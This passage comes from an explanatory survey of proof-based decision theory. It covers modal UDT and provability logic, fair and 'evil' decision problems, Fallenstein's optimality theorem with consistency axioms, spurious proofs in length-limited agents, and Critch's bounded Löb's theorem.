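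The real agent behaves as it does in the higher worlds, so it takes the default. It gets 10 if the programmer made action 1 the default and 5 if the programmer chose action 2. If the agent's axioms also included the true statement that □□□□⊥ is false, it could prove that action 1 yields 10, and it would take action 1 whatever its default.

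## How much deductive power does the agent need to choose correctly?

Modal UDT can miss the best outcome because PA is too weak to prove what an action leads to. In the last example, adding the true axiom that □□□□⊥ is false fixed this. In November 2014 Fallenstein proved that a suitable true axiom exists for every problem in a large class of fair problems. But whichever axiom the agent uses, it does badly on some fair problem.

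### What counts as a fair problem

Fallenstein defines a modal decision problem as a list of formulas, one for each outcome, ordered from best to worst, whose variables stand for the agent's possible actions. A modal decision theory is a list of formulas, one for each action, whose variables stand for the outcomes and occur only inside boxes. GL has to prove that exactly one formula on each list is true, so that every agent takes one action and gets one outcome. Outcomes that the agent values equally count as one.

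A fair problem rewards agents for what they do and ignores how they came to do it. If Omega left the opaque box in Newcomb's problem empty for followers of one particular theory, the problem would be unfair. To make this precise, let a and b describe the actions of two agents, and let P(a) and P(b) describe the outcomes they get. The problem P is provably extensional if GL proves:

(a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b))

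Two agents who take the same action provably get the same outcome. This is easy to check when the agent's action appears only outside boxes in the problem's formulas, because the statement is then a tautology of ordinary logic.

Replacing a statement inside a box with another of the same truth value can change the truth value of the whole formula, because two statements can both be true while PA proves only one of them. For example, ⊤ and ¬□⊥ are both true, but PA can't prove ¬□⊥.

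The trap from the earlier sections, where taking the 10 yields nothing if PA proves that the agent won't take it, is fair but not provably extensional. It is fair because in reality every agent that takes the 10 gets 10. It is not provably extensional because in world 1 of the chain, two programs that both take the 10 get different amounts. A program that always takes the 10 gets 10. A program that takes it only if PA is consistent gets 0, because it doesn't take the 10 in world 0, and so in world 1 it counts as provable that it won't.

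Provable extensionality is a weaker condition than transparency. It requires PA to prove only that the action determines the outcome, whereas transparency also requires PA to prove which outcome each action leads to. The artificial universe at the end of the last section is provably extensional but not transparent.

### A fair problem for any theory to fail

The LessWrong user drnickbone argued that every decision theory does badly on some fair problem. One of his examples concerns Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, a relative of UDT. In a version of Newcomb's problem, Omega simulates an agent that follows this theory and fills the opaque box only if the simulated agent takes one box. The problem is fair in the sense that the payoff depends only on which boxes the real agent takes. A real agent that follows the theory reasons that its choice will match the simulation, so it takes one box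 and gets $1,000,000. Agents that follow other theories can work out that the box is full, take both and get $1,001,000.

Fallenstein turned this argument into a theorem about provability logic. For any modal decision theory T with at least two actions and two outcomes, there is an "evil" problem in which an agent gets the second-best outcome if it takes the action T would take in that same problem, and the best outcome if it takes any other action.

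The definition looks circular, but the fixed-point theorem makes it legitimate:

1. Let F(a, b) be a problem that gives the best outcome if the actions a and b differ, and the second-best if they are the same.
2. Let B be the action that T takes when it faces F(B, B), where its own action fills both places. The fixed-point theorem guarantees that there is such a B, because T mentions outcomes only inside boxes.
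3. Define the evil problem as P(a) = F(a, B).

When T faces P, T's action takes the place of a. This is the situation that defines B, so T takes action B and gets the second-best outcome. In the formulas for P, a appears only outside boxes, so P is provably extensional. A program that always takes some action other than B gets the best outcome on P, so no modal decision theory does best on every provably extensional problem.

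Skalse (2021) gives a version outside formal logic in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*. An agent can take either a transparent box containing $1,000 or an opaque box, but not both. The opaque box is empty if a theory called XDT permits taking it, and otherwise contains $2,000.

| What XDT permits | In the opaque box | Followers of XDT get | Another agent could get |
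|---|---|---|---|
| Only the transparent box | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Only the opaque box | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Either box | 0 | 0 or 1,000 | 1,000 |

Setting this up only requires working out what XDT permits, which must be possible if anyone can follow XDT. It doesn't require predicting the agent who is choosing.

### Modal UDT against its evil problem

Fallenstein doesn't work out what modal UDT does on its own evil problem, but we can work it out from the chain of worlds. Suppose there are two actions and two outcomes, and the agent tests action 1 first. Modal UDT always gets the worse outcome on this problem, so "if I take action 1, I get the better outcome" is equivalent to "I don't take action 1". The same holds for action 2.

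In world 0 everything counts as provable, so the oracle answers yes to the first question and the agent takes action 1. In world 1 the oracle answers no about action 1, because the agent took it in world 0. It answers yes about action 2, so the agent takes action 2. By world 2 the agent has taken each action in some lower world and got the worse outcome, so neither action provably brings the better outcome. The agent then asks about the worse outcome, gets a yes for action 1 and takes it. The same happens in every higher world.

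So the real agent takes action 1 and gets the worse outcome, while a program that always takes action 2 gets the better one. PA can't prove that the agent takes action 1, because the statement is false in world 1. Adding the axiom ¬□⊥ wouldn't help, since it rules out only world 0. But the axiom ¬□□⊥, which means that PA with ¬□⊥ added is consistent, is true exactly from world 2 onwards. PA with this axiom can therefore prove that the agent takes action 1.

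An agent can also use the stronger system. For any axiom φ, PA with φ proves X exactly when PA proves φ → X, so GL can express provability in the stronger system as □(φ → X). On the chain, the agent then considers only the lower worlds where φ is true.

Now let modal UDT with the axiom ¬□□⊥ face the evil problem for modal UDT over plain PA.

| World | UDT over PA takes | UDT with ¬□□⊥ takes | Outcome for UDT with ¬□□⊥ |
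|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | worse |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | better |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | worse |
| 3 and above | 1 | 2 | better |

The stronger agent takes action 2 and gets the better outcome. Its system proves that the weaker agent takes action 1, and therefore that action 2 leads to the better outcome. The oracle can't also return yes for action 1, because the stronger agent would then take action 1 and get the worse outcome, which would make a provable statement false.

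This stronger agent has an evil problem of its own, in which it takes action 1 in worlds 0 to 2, action 2 in world 3, and action 1 from world 4 onwards. It therefore gets the worse outcome again. PA needs the axiom ¬□□□□⊥ to prove that the agent takes action 1.

The same calculation works for the axiom ¬□ⁿ⊥ with any number n of boxes, where n = 0 gives plain PA. The evil problem for the agent with n boxes gives the worse outcome to every version of modal UDT with n boxes or fewer, and the better outcome to every version with more. One extra box is therefore enough to get the better outcome, even though predicting the weaker agent takes two.

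### Why some true axiom is always enough

For a provably extensional problem, let f(i) be the outcome of a program that always takes action i. f(i) has a definite value, even if PA can't prove what it is. By extensionality, every agent that takes action i gets f(i), so the best outcome any agent can get is the best of f(1), f(2) and so on.

Fallenstein's axiom φ simply states these facts, one for each action: "a program that always takes action i gets f(i)". The axiom is true by construction. PA with φ can then prove what each action would bring modal UDT:

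1. Suppose the agent takes action i. It then does the same as the program that always takes action i.
2. The problem is provably extensional, so the agent gets the same outcome as that program.
3. By φ, that outcome is f(i).

So for every action i, PA with φ proves "if the agent takes action i, it gets f(i)". Let u be the best outcome available. At least one action leads to u, and PA with φ proves that it does. The agent searches from the best outcome to the worst and PA with φ is sound, so the agent gets at least u, for the same reason that it gets the best provable outcome when it uses plain PA. No agent can get more than u, so the agent gets exactly u.

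This works only if the axiom is true. Suppose action 2 always yields 5, and action 1 yields 10 if PA is inconsistent and 0 otherwise. An agent that uses the false axiom □⊥ can prove that action 1 yields 10, so it takes action 1 and gets 0.

More deductive power doesn't make up for a bad search order. In the five-and-ten problem, PA already proves both true payoffs, yet an agent that records one outcome per action still takes the 5 under some search orders. Adding true axioms doesn't change this, because Benson-Tilsen's argument assumes only that the system is sound and can prove what the true payoffs and the search order are.

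The chicken rule does protect such an agent. According to a comment under *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*, Fallenstein checked that the optimality result also holds for a version of modal UDT with the chicken rule. This is expected because φ lets the agent's system prove the true payoff of every action, and the rule keeps the system from proving any other payoff.

### Doing at least as well as a competitor

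*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves a stronger theorem, which Paul Christiano suggested. On a provably extensional problem, modal UDT does at least as well as any other modal decision theory T if modal UDT uses a true axiom that lets it prove which action T takes and which outcome T gets.

Suppose the agent can prove that T takes action 3 and gets outcome u. By extensionality, the agent would get the same outcome if it also took action 3. So the agent can prove "if I take action 3, I get u", and its search stops at that statement or an earlier one. By soundness, it gets u or something better.

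Fallenstein's first theorem follows if T is a program that always takes a best action. The agent then needs to know the outcome of only that action.

The theorem's condition is sufficient but not always necessary. In the evil problem for modal UDT over PA, an agent with the axiom ¬□⊥ can't prove what a program that always takes action 2 would get, but it still gets the better outcome, as the calculation with n boxes showed. It can prove that if it takes action 2, it gets the better outcome, because in every world where ¬□⊥ is true, it takes action 2 only where modal UDT over PA takes action 1.

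### Consistency axioms are enough

Fallenstein's axiom contains the solution to the decision problem, but Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff found that the agent doesn't need it. According to a comment under *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*, the agent needs only the consistency axiom ¬□ⁿ⊥ for some sufficiently large n, which doesn't mention the decision problem.

The simplification works because the truth value of a formula without variables eventually stops changing as one goes up the chain of worlds:

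- ⊤ is true in every world and ⊥ is false in every world.
- If X and Y each stop changing at some point, so do "X and Y", "X or Y" and "not X".
- □X can change only once, from true to false.

Suppose a formula's truth value has stopped changing by world n. The axiom ¬□ⁿ⊥ is true in world n and every higher world, and false in every lower one. PA with this axiom therefore proves the formula if it is true and proves its negation if it is false. Everything in Fallenstein's φ is a formula without variables, so PA with this axiom proves all of φ when n is large enough. The comment first describes this decidability result as an unpublished folk theorem, but a later note credits Boolos, a logician known for his work on provability logic, with an earlier proof.

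Counting how deeply the boxes are nested gives a large enough n, because each level of nesting can make a formula stop changing at most one world later. For example, □⊥ stops changing by world 1 and □□⊥ by world 2. The artificial universe in the last section used □□□□⊥, so ¬□□□□⊥ is strong enough. For a provably extensional problem written as formulas about the agent's action, with boxes nested at most 50 deep, modal UDT with ¬□⁵⁰⊥ gets the best outcome.

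The trap shows why the theorem requires provable extensionality. In a provably extensional problem, a strong enough consistency axiom makes the order in which modal UDT tests the actions irrelevant, except for breaking ties. In the trap, the order still determines the payoff. If the agent tests taking the 10 first, any consistency axiom with at least one box leads it to take the 10 and get 10. If it tests taking the 5 first, it takes the 5 and gets 5, however many boxes the axiom has.

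To see why, suppose the axiom has n boxes and the agent tests taking the 5 first. In worlds 0 to n, the axiom is false in every lower world, so the oracle answers yes to the first question and the agent takes the 5. In world n + 1, the agent knows that taking the 5 doesn't pay 10, and the oracle answers yes about taking the 10, so the agent takes the 10. But because it took the 5 in every lower world, it counts as provable that it won't take the 10, so the 10 pays 0. From the next world onwards, the agent can no longer prove that the 10 pays 10, so it takes the 5.

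### The axiom comes after the problem

The optimality theorem shows that for every provably extensional problem, there is a true axiom with which modal UDT gets the best outcome. No single true axiom works for all such problems, because each version of modal UDT fails on its own evil problem.

Whoever builds the agent has to choose its axiom with some idea of the problems it will face. It is enough to know a limit on how deeply the boxes in those problems are nested. But someone who can build a problem after seeing the agent's code can always nest boxes more deeply than the agent's axiom covers.

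Predicting the agent from outside raises the same difficulty. *PA 100 cannot always predict modal UDT* considers a version whose later proof searches use stronger systems than its earlier ones. In some environments, PA fails to predict this agent even with consistency axioms that might seem sufficient.

A fixed axiom can be too weak to determine what ordinary modal UDT does, even in a universe where every action has the same outcome. Suppose there are 101 actions, and all of them lead to the worse of two outcomes. In world 0 the agent takes action 1, in world 1 action 2, and so on up to action 101 in world 100, because once an action has failed in one world, the agent can't prove in later worlds that it leads to the better outcome. From world 101 onwards the agent takes action 1. PA with the axiom ¬□¹⁰⁰⊥ rules out only worlds 0 to 99, so it doesn't prove whether the agent takes action 1 or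 action 101. An axiom with one more box would prove that the agent takes action 1.

A designer could also give the agent the consistency axioms for every n at once. Such an agent is no longer a modal decision theory in Fallenstein's sense, because GL has no formula for provability from infinitely many axioms. But PA with all these axioms is still sound, and it proves every true variable-free formula of GL. The proof of the optimality theorem therefore still applies, and this one agent gets the best outcome in every provably extensional problem that GL can express. Someone can still build an evil problem for it by referring to proofs from its full set of axioms, but this takes a richer language than GL.

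### Does failing an evil problem show a defect?

One commenter under Fallenstein's post on evil problems suggested that choosing randomly removes the difficulty, provided that the universe can't observe the agent's randomness. With two actions, an agent that tosses a coin would match the predicted action only half the time. Someone pointed out in reply that drnickbone had already extended his argument to such agents. In his second example, Omega puts a million dollars in whichever of ten boxes a follower of timeless decision theory is least likely to take, or the lowest-numbered of these if several tie. The theory's followers do best to pick each box with equal probability, which gives them a 10 percent chance of winning. All ten boxes then tie, so anyone else can work out that the money is in box 1 and take it.

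A further comment in that discussion calls this a computational trick. To win, the other agent first has to work out what the losing agent does, so it has to think strictly longer, and an agent that thinks longer will unsurprisingly do better sometimes. The losing agent could do just as well if someone told it what the winner decides. On this view, the winner knows something extra, but its way of making decisions is no wiser.

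Christiano's theorem supports this view, since modal UDT matches any competitor whose action and outcome it can prove. The agents with more boxes in their axioms support it too, because they follow the same procedure as the agents they beat. But a program that always takes action 2 also beats modal UDT over PA on its evil problem, without computing anything. That seems more like luck than good reasoning, since the same program fails on any problem that rewards action 1.

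A follow-up comment gives a harder case for the computational reply. Omega puts 1,000,000 dollars in the opaque box in Newcomb's problem if an updateless agent would take one box after being told that a causal agent takes both. A real updateless agent that has been told this should still take one box, because its choice determines what Omega predicted. It then gets 1,000,000 dollars, while the causal agent takes both boxes and gets 1,001,000. Telling the updateless agent what its competitor does no longer lets it win as much as the causal agent, because the agent in Omega's simulation is told the same thing.

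Modal UDT has the same difficulty with its own evil problem. If it could prove that some other program gets the best outcome there, Christiano's theorem would imply that modal UDT does too, which is impossible, so it can never prove this. Adding the missing fact as an axiom produces a different agent, which has a new evil problem of its own.

Skalse considers whether one can exclude such problems as unfair. The agent has a better option available. Some causal decision theorists defend their losses in Newcomb's problem by saying that the predictor offers them worse options, but they can't say that here, because the boxes' contents don't depend on which theory the agent follows.

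A more promising response is that followers of different theories face different problems, because they know different things when they choose. An agent that knows it follows XDT can infer from its own choice what is in the opaque box, while a follower of another theory can't. Skalse thinks this response might work, but it would also apply to the ordinary Newcomb's problem, where agents who know which theory they follow can predict their own choices and so infer what the box holds. A causal and an evidential agent would then face different problems, and one couldn't compare the theories by their winnings.

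The disagreement is partly about which alternative to compare the agent with. Fallenstein distinguishes between asking what would happen if a different agent took this agent's place and asking what would happen if the agent's own algorithm returned a different action. If a different agent is allowed, modal UDT could have done better on its evil problem. If only the algorithm's output changes, the prediction in the evil problem would have changed to match, so the agent would still have got the second-best outcome.

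The optimality theorem uses the first standard, but UDT itself calls for the second, since it treats a choice as the output of an algorithm wherever someone runs or predicts it. By UDT's own standard, modal UDT makes no mistake on its evil problem. Skalse discusses a similar defence of XDT, which says that XDT is right to recommend the transparent box because its followers would get nothing if it recommended the opaque one. But a follower of another theory is presumably also right to take the opaque box, so the rational choice would depend on which theory the agent already follows.

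One commenter on drnickbone's examples doubted that the line between fair and unfair problems matters much, and thought it would be more useful to find out which problems agents will actually face. Since people may understand this better later, the commenter argued against fixing a formal decision theory now and for building agents that can keep reasoning about decision theory as philosophers do.

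## What changes when the agent can search only proofs of limited length?

A real program has no provability oracle, so it has to check possible proofs one by one, and it has to stop searching at some point in order to act. The agent cannot use a proof that exists but is too long for it to find.

Removing the oracle also lets PA prove more about the agent, which is now an ordinary program that stops. PA can prove what the agent returns by following its run step by step, so spurious proofs exist for every action the agent rejects. The agent never reaches the step-by-step proof, because that proof must describe the agent's whole search and is longer than any proof the agent checks. But there may be shorter spurious proofs. Slepnev says in the discussion under *A model of UDT without proof limits* (2012) that the challenge is to keep the agent from finding one before it returns a value.

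### An agent with a fixed limit

Slepnev's earlier agent, from *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010), needs no oracle. It searches all proofs up to a fixed length and collects every theorem of the form "if I do a, I get u". It then takes the action in the theorem with the highest payoff. In Newcomb's problem it finds the same two theorems as the oracle agent and takes one box. Like modal UDT, it makes the "if" part of its chosen theorem true, so it gets the highest payoff in any theorem it found.

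A commenter under the post explains why spurious proofs don't mislead the agent. To apply the argument to the five-and-ten problem, suppose the agent finds a proof of "A = 10 → U = 0". It also finds the genuine proof of "A = 10 → U = 10", which is short because it follows directly from the code of U. Together the two prove "A ≠ 10", and a few more lines prove "A = 10 → U = 1,000,000". If those lines fit within the limit, the agent will act on that theorem or on one with an even higher payoff. U never returns that much, so PA would have proved something false. A spurious proof can therefore appear only so close to the limit that the extra lines don't fit. Even then it is harmless, because the agent also finds the genuine theorem and acts on the theorem with the highest payoff.

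All this depends on the genuine proof being short. If U runs a long computation before it pays the 10, the genuine proof may not fit within the limit. The agent may then find only "A = 5 → U = 5" and take the 5, even without a spurious proof. If the agent stops at the first theorem it finds for each action, the genuine proof must also come first.

One could write Slepnev's program today in any programming language, but he admits that it is completely impractical. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ texts of 100 characters to check.

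### A proof that makes itself true

In March 2012 Slepnev published *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, in which the agent gets its proof from another program, Q. The agent checks the proof, and if it is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action.

```
U:
    if A(Q()) = 1:  return 5
    otherwise:      return 10

A(P):
    if P is a valid proof that some action a is best:  return a
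    otherwise:  solve the problem some other way
```

Here "a is best" means that taking action a yields some payoff u, and not taking it yields at most u. Let X be this statement for action 1 and a payoff of 5: "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 5, and if it doesn't, it gets at most 5". Q goes through all proofs until it finds a proof of X, then passes that proof to the agent. X and Q refer to each other, which quining makes possible.

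1. Suppose X has a proof. Q looks for nothing else, so it finds a proof of X.
2. The agent checks the proof, finds it valid and takes action 1.
3. U returns 5, so the first half of X is true. The second half is true because the agent did take action 1.
4. So if X is provable, X is true. PA can prove this from the code of the three programs.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves X.

Q therefore finds a proof of X, and the agent takes action 1 and gets 5, although any other action would have given it 10. The agent checked the proof, which contained no mistake. Slepnev concludes that an agent can't rely on just any source of valid mathematical arguments, because valid arguments can lead it to take arbitrary actions. This is a difficulty for Dai's "mathematical intuition", which was supposed to supply such arguments.

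A commenter under a copy of the post, titled *A model of UDT with a malicious proof searcher*, attributes the problem to Q skipping the genuine proof that action 2 is best. An ordinary search accepts any proof that an action is best, including that one. Because Q instead keeps searching for X, PA can prove in line 1 what Q will find.

### When the genuine proof is the longer one

Q is malicious by design, but Slepnev worried that a search could go wrong in the same way by accident. Suppose U runs a billion steps of complicated computation before it returns the 10. Unless there is a shortcut, the genuine proof that action 2 yields 10 has to follow all those steps. The spurious proof for action 1 can skip that branch because it shows that the agent never reaches it, so its length stays about the same.

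A designer might reasonably tell the agent to look first at actions likely to have short proofs. The agent may then find the spurious proof first and take the 5. If the long branch returned 0 instead of 10, the same spurious proof might lead the agent to the right action.

Slepnev didn't prove that an ordinary search by length has to fail like this. Commenters tried to build a universe in which an agent that searches all proofs from the shortest up must find a chosen spurious proof first, but the discussion ended without an agreed example. The difficulty is in line 1 above, where PA has to prove that if X is provable, the agent acts on X. An ordinary search might find some other proof earlier.

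In one attempt, U itself searched for a proof of X. If it found one, it would return 5 for action 1 and 0 for any other action. This makes X provable for every agent, so U does return 0 for the other actions. Action 1 is then the right choice, and the example no longer shows a mistake.

### Guarding the first proofs found

Slepnev's *A model of UDT without proof limits*, from the same month, drops the fixed maximum. The agent works in three steps:

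1. Search for proofs of statements of the form "if I do a, I get u" until there is at least one for every action.
2. Let L be the length of the longest proof found. Search all proofs shorter than 10ᴸ for one that shows "I won't do a", for any action a. If there is one, do a.
3. Otherwise, take the action with the highest payoff found in step 1.

Step 2 is a chicken rule with a limit on proof length. Without an oracle, the agent can't apply the full rule, because searching all proofs would never end. PA can still prove what the agent does under the limited rule, but any such proof must be at least 10ᴸ characters long.

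Slepnev sketches why this works in a universe where action 1 gives utility 5 and action 2 gives utility 10. Suppose the agent finds the spurious theorem "A = 2 → U = 0" in step 1. The proof must include the theorem itself, so it is probably longer than the code of U, and so is L. In this simple case, 10ᴸ characters are clearly enough for the genuine proof of "A = 2 → U = 10" as well. Together, the two proofs give a fairly short proof of "A ≠ 2". The agent finds that proof in step 2 and takes action 2, but a sound system can't prove "A ≠ 2" if the agent takes action 2. So the agent never finds the spurious theorem in step 1.

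Slepnev expects the same argument to work for Newcomb's problem and for the Prisoner's Dilemma between copies. But the argument depends on how U is written, so it may fail if U is replaced by another program that returns the same value. With an oracle, the way U was written made no difference as long as PA could prove the two versions equivalent. Slepnev doesn't mind the change, because "logically equivalent" only means that two programs return the same value, and he doesn't want all universes with the same result to count as the same decision problem.

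The argument also fails if the genuine proof is exponentially longer than a spurious one. A short piece of code can easily run for more than 10ᴸ steps, so the long computation from the last example would be enough to make the argument fail. This failure doesn't prove that the agent chooses badly in that example. Slepnev thought someone could probably construct a problem that defeats this agent, but he hadn't found one.

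Several commenters wondered why the limit has to be so high. If a spurious proof works by first showing "I won't do a", that statement has a proof no longer than L, so searching up to L is enough to catch it. Slepnev agreed that L + 1 should be enough in practice, and said the fast-growing limit was mainly for reassurance and to make the agent easier to reason about. Another commenter defended the higher limit because, with a limit of L + 1, the agent might act on a proof of length L while a proof of a different payoff for the same action existed at length L + 10. Such a small difference in length is a poor reason to trust the shorter proof.

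### Löb's theorem with a length limit

Many arguments about these agents use Löb's theorem, which starts from a proof of "if X is provable, then X". For a program that looks only at proofs of up to k characters, PA can usually prove just "if X has a proof of at most k characters, then X". This statement is weaker and sometimes trivial. If k is 3, no proof fits, so the "if" part is false and the implication holds even when X is false. A bounded version of the theorem can therefore hold only for large enough limits.

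Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved such a version. Many people had expected one to hold, but Critch, in *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, writes that he had never seen a satisfactory proof and was a little suspicious. The theorem concerns a statement p(k) about a number k and a computable function f:

> Suppose PA proves, for every k, that if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. Then there is a number k̂ such that PA proves p(k) for every k greater than k̂.

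Critch counts characters because a proof of three lines could have a line too long for any computer to store. He also lets the proof system write numbers in binary and introduce abbreviations. He then needs estimates of how much longer a proof becomes at each kind of step:

- If "X → Y" has a proof of a characters and X has one of b characters, then Y has a proof of a + b + c characters, where c is a constant.
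- If a proof of N characters shows that something holds for every k, then it has a proof for any particular k of about 2N + log k characters, plus a constant. The logarithm is roughly the number of binary digits in k.
- If X has a proof of at most k characters, PA can prove that fact in at most E(k) characters. E measures how much a proof grows when PA has to describe it and check it.

f(k) has to grow faster than E(c log k) for every constant c. Critch expects E(k) to be roughly proportional to k in a well-designed theorem prover, since checking a line mostly means comparing pieces of text. Then f only has to grow faster than log k, so f(k) = k or even f(k) = √k is enough.

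The proof follows the ordinary proof of Löb's theorem, with added bounds on proof length. The self-referring statement is now "if this statement has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)", where g grows faster than log k but slowly enough that E(g(k)) stays well below f(k). PA proves this statement for all large k in a single proof. For any particular k, the proof needs only a fixed number of characters plus the digits of k, which is less than g(k) when k is large. So the "if" part is true, and p(k) follows. The parameter k is essential because it lets one general proof cover all the individual cases.

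The program in the first section uses an oracle to check whether PA proves "this program returns 1", and returns 1 if the answer is yes. A bounded version replaces the oracle with a search through all proofs of up to k characters. PA can still prove from the code that if the search succeeds, the program returns 1. By the bounded theorem, the program returns 1 for every k above some threshold.

Critch doesn't calculate the threshold, k̂. In *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, Stevens worries that k̂ might be a non-standard number in a non-standard model of PA, and that the theorem would then be of no use for ordinary limits. But in Critch's statement of the theorem, k̂ is an ordinary number chosen from outside PA, and the proof in PA covers every k above it.

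### The search order still matters

The bounded theorem also shows that a length limit doesn't cure the agent that took the 5 in the five-and-ten problem. That agent tests 5 first for taking the 5 and 0 first for taking the 10. Let it search proofs of up to k characters for each question instead of asking an oracle. Critch doesn't discuss this agent, but his theorem applies to it:

1. For large k, the agent records 5 for taking the 5, since the genuine proof is short.
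2. Suppose "the agent takes the 5" has a proof of at most k/2 characters. A few more lines prove "if the agent takes the 10, it gets 0", and for large k they fit into the remaining k/2 characters.
3. The agent then records 0 for taking the 10, compares 5 with 0 and takes the 5.

PA can prove all this for every large k. So whenever the statement "the agent takes the 5" has a proof of at most k/2 characters, the statement is true. Since k/2 grows much faster than log k, the agent takes the 5 for every limit above some threshold.

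A low limit can protect the same agent. If k is large enough for the genuine proofs but too small for the spurious one, the agent finds no proof of "if the agent takes the 10, it gets 0". It then proves the true payoff and takes the 10. With a higher limit, it can find the spurious proof and choose worse.

### An optimality result without a published proof

Fallenstein's optimality theorem for modal UDT assumes an oracle, but it began as a result about proofs of limited length, which Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Kenny Easwaran proved in 2014. Fallenstein published the oracle version that November and left the bounded version for a later post because it was more complicated. No published proof of the bounded version seems to have followed, so its exact conditions remain unclear.

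Part of the reasoning carries over, since an agent that searches from the best outcome downwards still gets the best payoff it can prove within its limit. If everything in the universe is an ordinary program that halts, PA can prove what a program that always takes a given action would get. The agent then doesn't need stronger axioms to prove those payoffs, but it may need them to keep the proofs short. Fallenstein's axiom, which states the payoff of each action, would let the agent avoid following a long computation. One would still have to show that the other steps, such as the proof that the payoff depends only on the action, also fit within the limit.

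### Payoffs the agent can't compare

Even with an oracle, the agent may have trouble when payoffs are real numbers. At the end of its search it has to pick the highest payoff, and *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* argues that no procedure, with or without an oracle, can always determine whether two real numbers are equal.

Whether a halting oracle is enough to compare two payoffs depends on how the theorems describe them. If ordinary programs can calculate both numbers to any precision, the oracle is enough, because a search for a difference between them halts exactly when they differ. But a theorem might also describe a payoff as "π if A = 1, and 4 otherwise", and whether that is more than 3.5 depends on the choice the agent is trying to make.

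The post proposes searching for lower bounds to avoid such descriptions. For a fixed time, the agent collects proofs of statements like "A = a → U ≥ u", where u is an ordinary fraction, then takes the action with the highest bound. The agent needs neither an oracle nor a chicken rule. If the proof system is sound, the agent gets at least the highest bound it found, so in Newcomb's problem it takes one box once it has had time to prove "A = 1 → U ≥ 1,000,000".

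If the time is too short, the agent can still miss the best action. Suppose action 1 yields π and action 2 yields 3.14. An agent that has proved only "at least 3.1" for action 1 and "at least 3.14" for action 2 takes action 2, though it loses less than 0.002. A commenter suggested finding an upper and a lower bound for every action and waiting until the ranges no longer overlap. A reply objected that this brings back spurious proofs. If the agent quickly proves that it won't take one box, it can also prove that one-boxing yields exactly 0, so the ranges stop overlapping at once and the agent takes both boxes. The commenter pointed out that a chicken rule would prevent this. But the ranges would still never stop overlapping if two actions yielded exactly the same amount.

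### When every question has a price

Alternatively, the agent can keep its oracle but lose some payoff, say one unit, for each question it asks. The proofs are easiest to handle if they concern only the value of U before this deduction. In the five-and-ten problem, with possible payoffs of 10, 5 and 0, three agents that all take the 10 then end up with different totals because they ask different numbers of questions.

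| Agent | Questions asked | Payoff after the charge |
|---|---|---|
| Modal UDT, testing the 10 first | 1 | 9 |
| Modal UDT, testing the 5 first | 2 | 8 |
| Chicken rule, then both lists in the order 10, 5, 0 | 5 | 5 |

The agent with the chicken rule uses two questions for the rule, two for the payoff of taking the 5, and one for the payoff of taking the 10. It would have done just as well by taking the 5 without asking any questions.

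With a charge, the search order affects the payoff even when it doesn't affect the action. The problem is also no longer fair in Fallenstein's sense, because the final payoff doesn't depend only on the agent's action. The optimality theorem therefore doesn't cover it, and a program that takes the 10 without asking questions beats all three agents.

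## What happens when others in the environment reason about the agent?

Fallenstein's optimality theorem doesn't apply when the payoff depends on what someone else can prove or predict about the agent, because two agents can then take the same action and get different payoffs. The same is true when there is a charge for each question.

The proof-based agents solved a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor ran the agent's program. Suppose instead that the predictor asks an oracle whether PA proves that the agent takes one box, and puts the million in the opaque box only if the answer is yes. A program that always takes one box still gets 1,000,000. Modal UDT's payoff can be worked out using the chain of worlds, where a statement counts as provable in a world if it is true in every lower world.

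| World | Agent tests one box first | Agent tests two boxes first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | one box, 1,000,000 | two boxes, 1,001,000 |
| 1 | two boxes, 1,001,000 | two boxes, 1,000 |
| 2 | two boxes, 1,000 | one box, 0 |
| 3 | one box, 0 | one box, 0 |
| 4 and above | default, with an empty opaque box | one box, 0 |

The real agent behaves as it does in the highest worlds. If it tests one box first, it finds no proof about either action and takes its default. The opaque box is empty, because the agent took two boxes in world 1 and so PA can't prove that it takes one. If the agent tests two boxes first, the only payoff it can prove is 0 for taking one box. It acts on that proof, takes one box and gets nothing, although taking two would have paid 1,000.

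Giving the agent consistency axioms doesn't win it the million. If it tests one-boxing first, the same pattern occurs further up the chain. If it tests two-boxing first, it can now prove that two-boxing pays 1,000, so it takes both boxes.

### Rewards for a provable choice

A simpler version of this problem keeps only the reward for being provable. For each action, there is a problem that pays a prize if PA proves that the agent takes that action, and nothing otherwise. A program that always takes that action wins the prize, but no modal decision theory can win two of these problems.

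In world 0, the oracle answers yes to every question, so a modal decision theory takes the same action there in all these problems. As with modal UDT, PA can never prove that the theory takes any other action. If the action in world 0 is action 1, the agent loses the problem that rewards action 2.

The predictor can avoid this obstacle by using PA with the axiom ¬□⊥, because it then ignores world 0. Suppose problem 1 pays 10 or nothing, problem 2 pays 9 or nothing, and the agent takes action 1 if PA proves that the payoff isn't 9, and action 2 otherwise.

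- In problem 1, PA can see from the code that the payoff is never 9. The agent provably takes action 1 and gets 10.
- In problem 2, the agent takes action 1 in world 0, but the payoff there is 9, because the predictor counts as having proved everything. From world 1 onwards the agent therefore can't prove that the payoff isn't 9, and takes action 2. The predictor proves this, and the agent gets 9.

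When these problems were first discussed, one conjecture was that a single decision theory can win all of them if the predictor has enough extra axioms for the number of actions. The agent also needs some way to tell the problems apart. If two of the problems each pay either 10 or nothing, then both pay 10 in every world up to and including the first one that the predictor considers. The agent has nothing to distinguish them by, so it takes the same action in that world in both problems and wins at most one.

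### Predicting the agent with PA+100

PA+n is PA with the added axiom ¬□ⁿ⊥. PA+100 can prove that many weaker systems are consistent, which suggests that it could predict any agent that uses only those systems. The mathematician Patrick LaVictoire conjectured something like this for an escalating version of modal UDT. This agent asks its first question about PA, and each time the oracle answers no, it asks the next question about a system with one more consistency axiom. Its later searches can therefore prove that its earlier ones failed.

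Both parts of the conjecture are false. The conjecture applied when the payoff is a simple function of the agent's action and of what PA+n predicts, with n larger than the number of searches. The first part was that PA+n would then predict the agent, and the second was that the agent would do at least as well as any program that always takes the same action.

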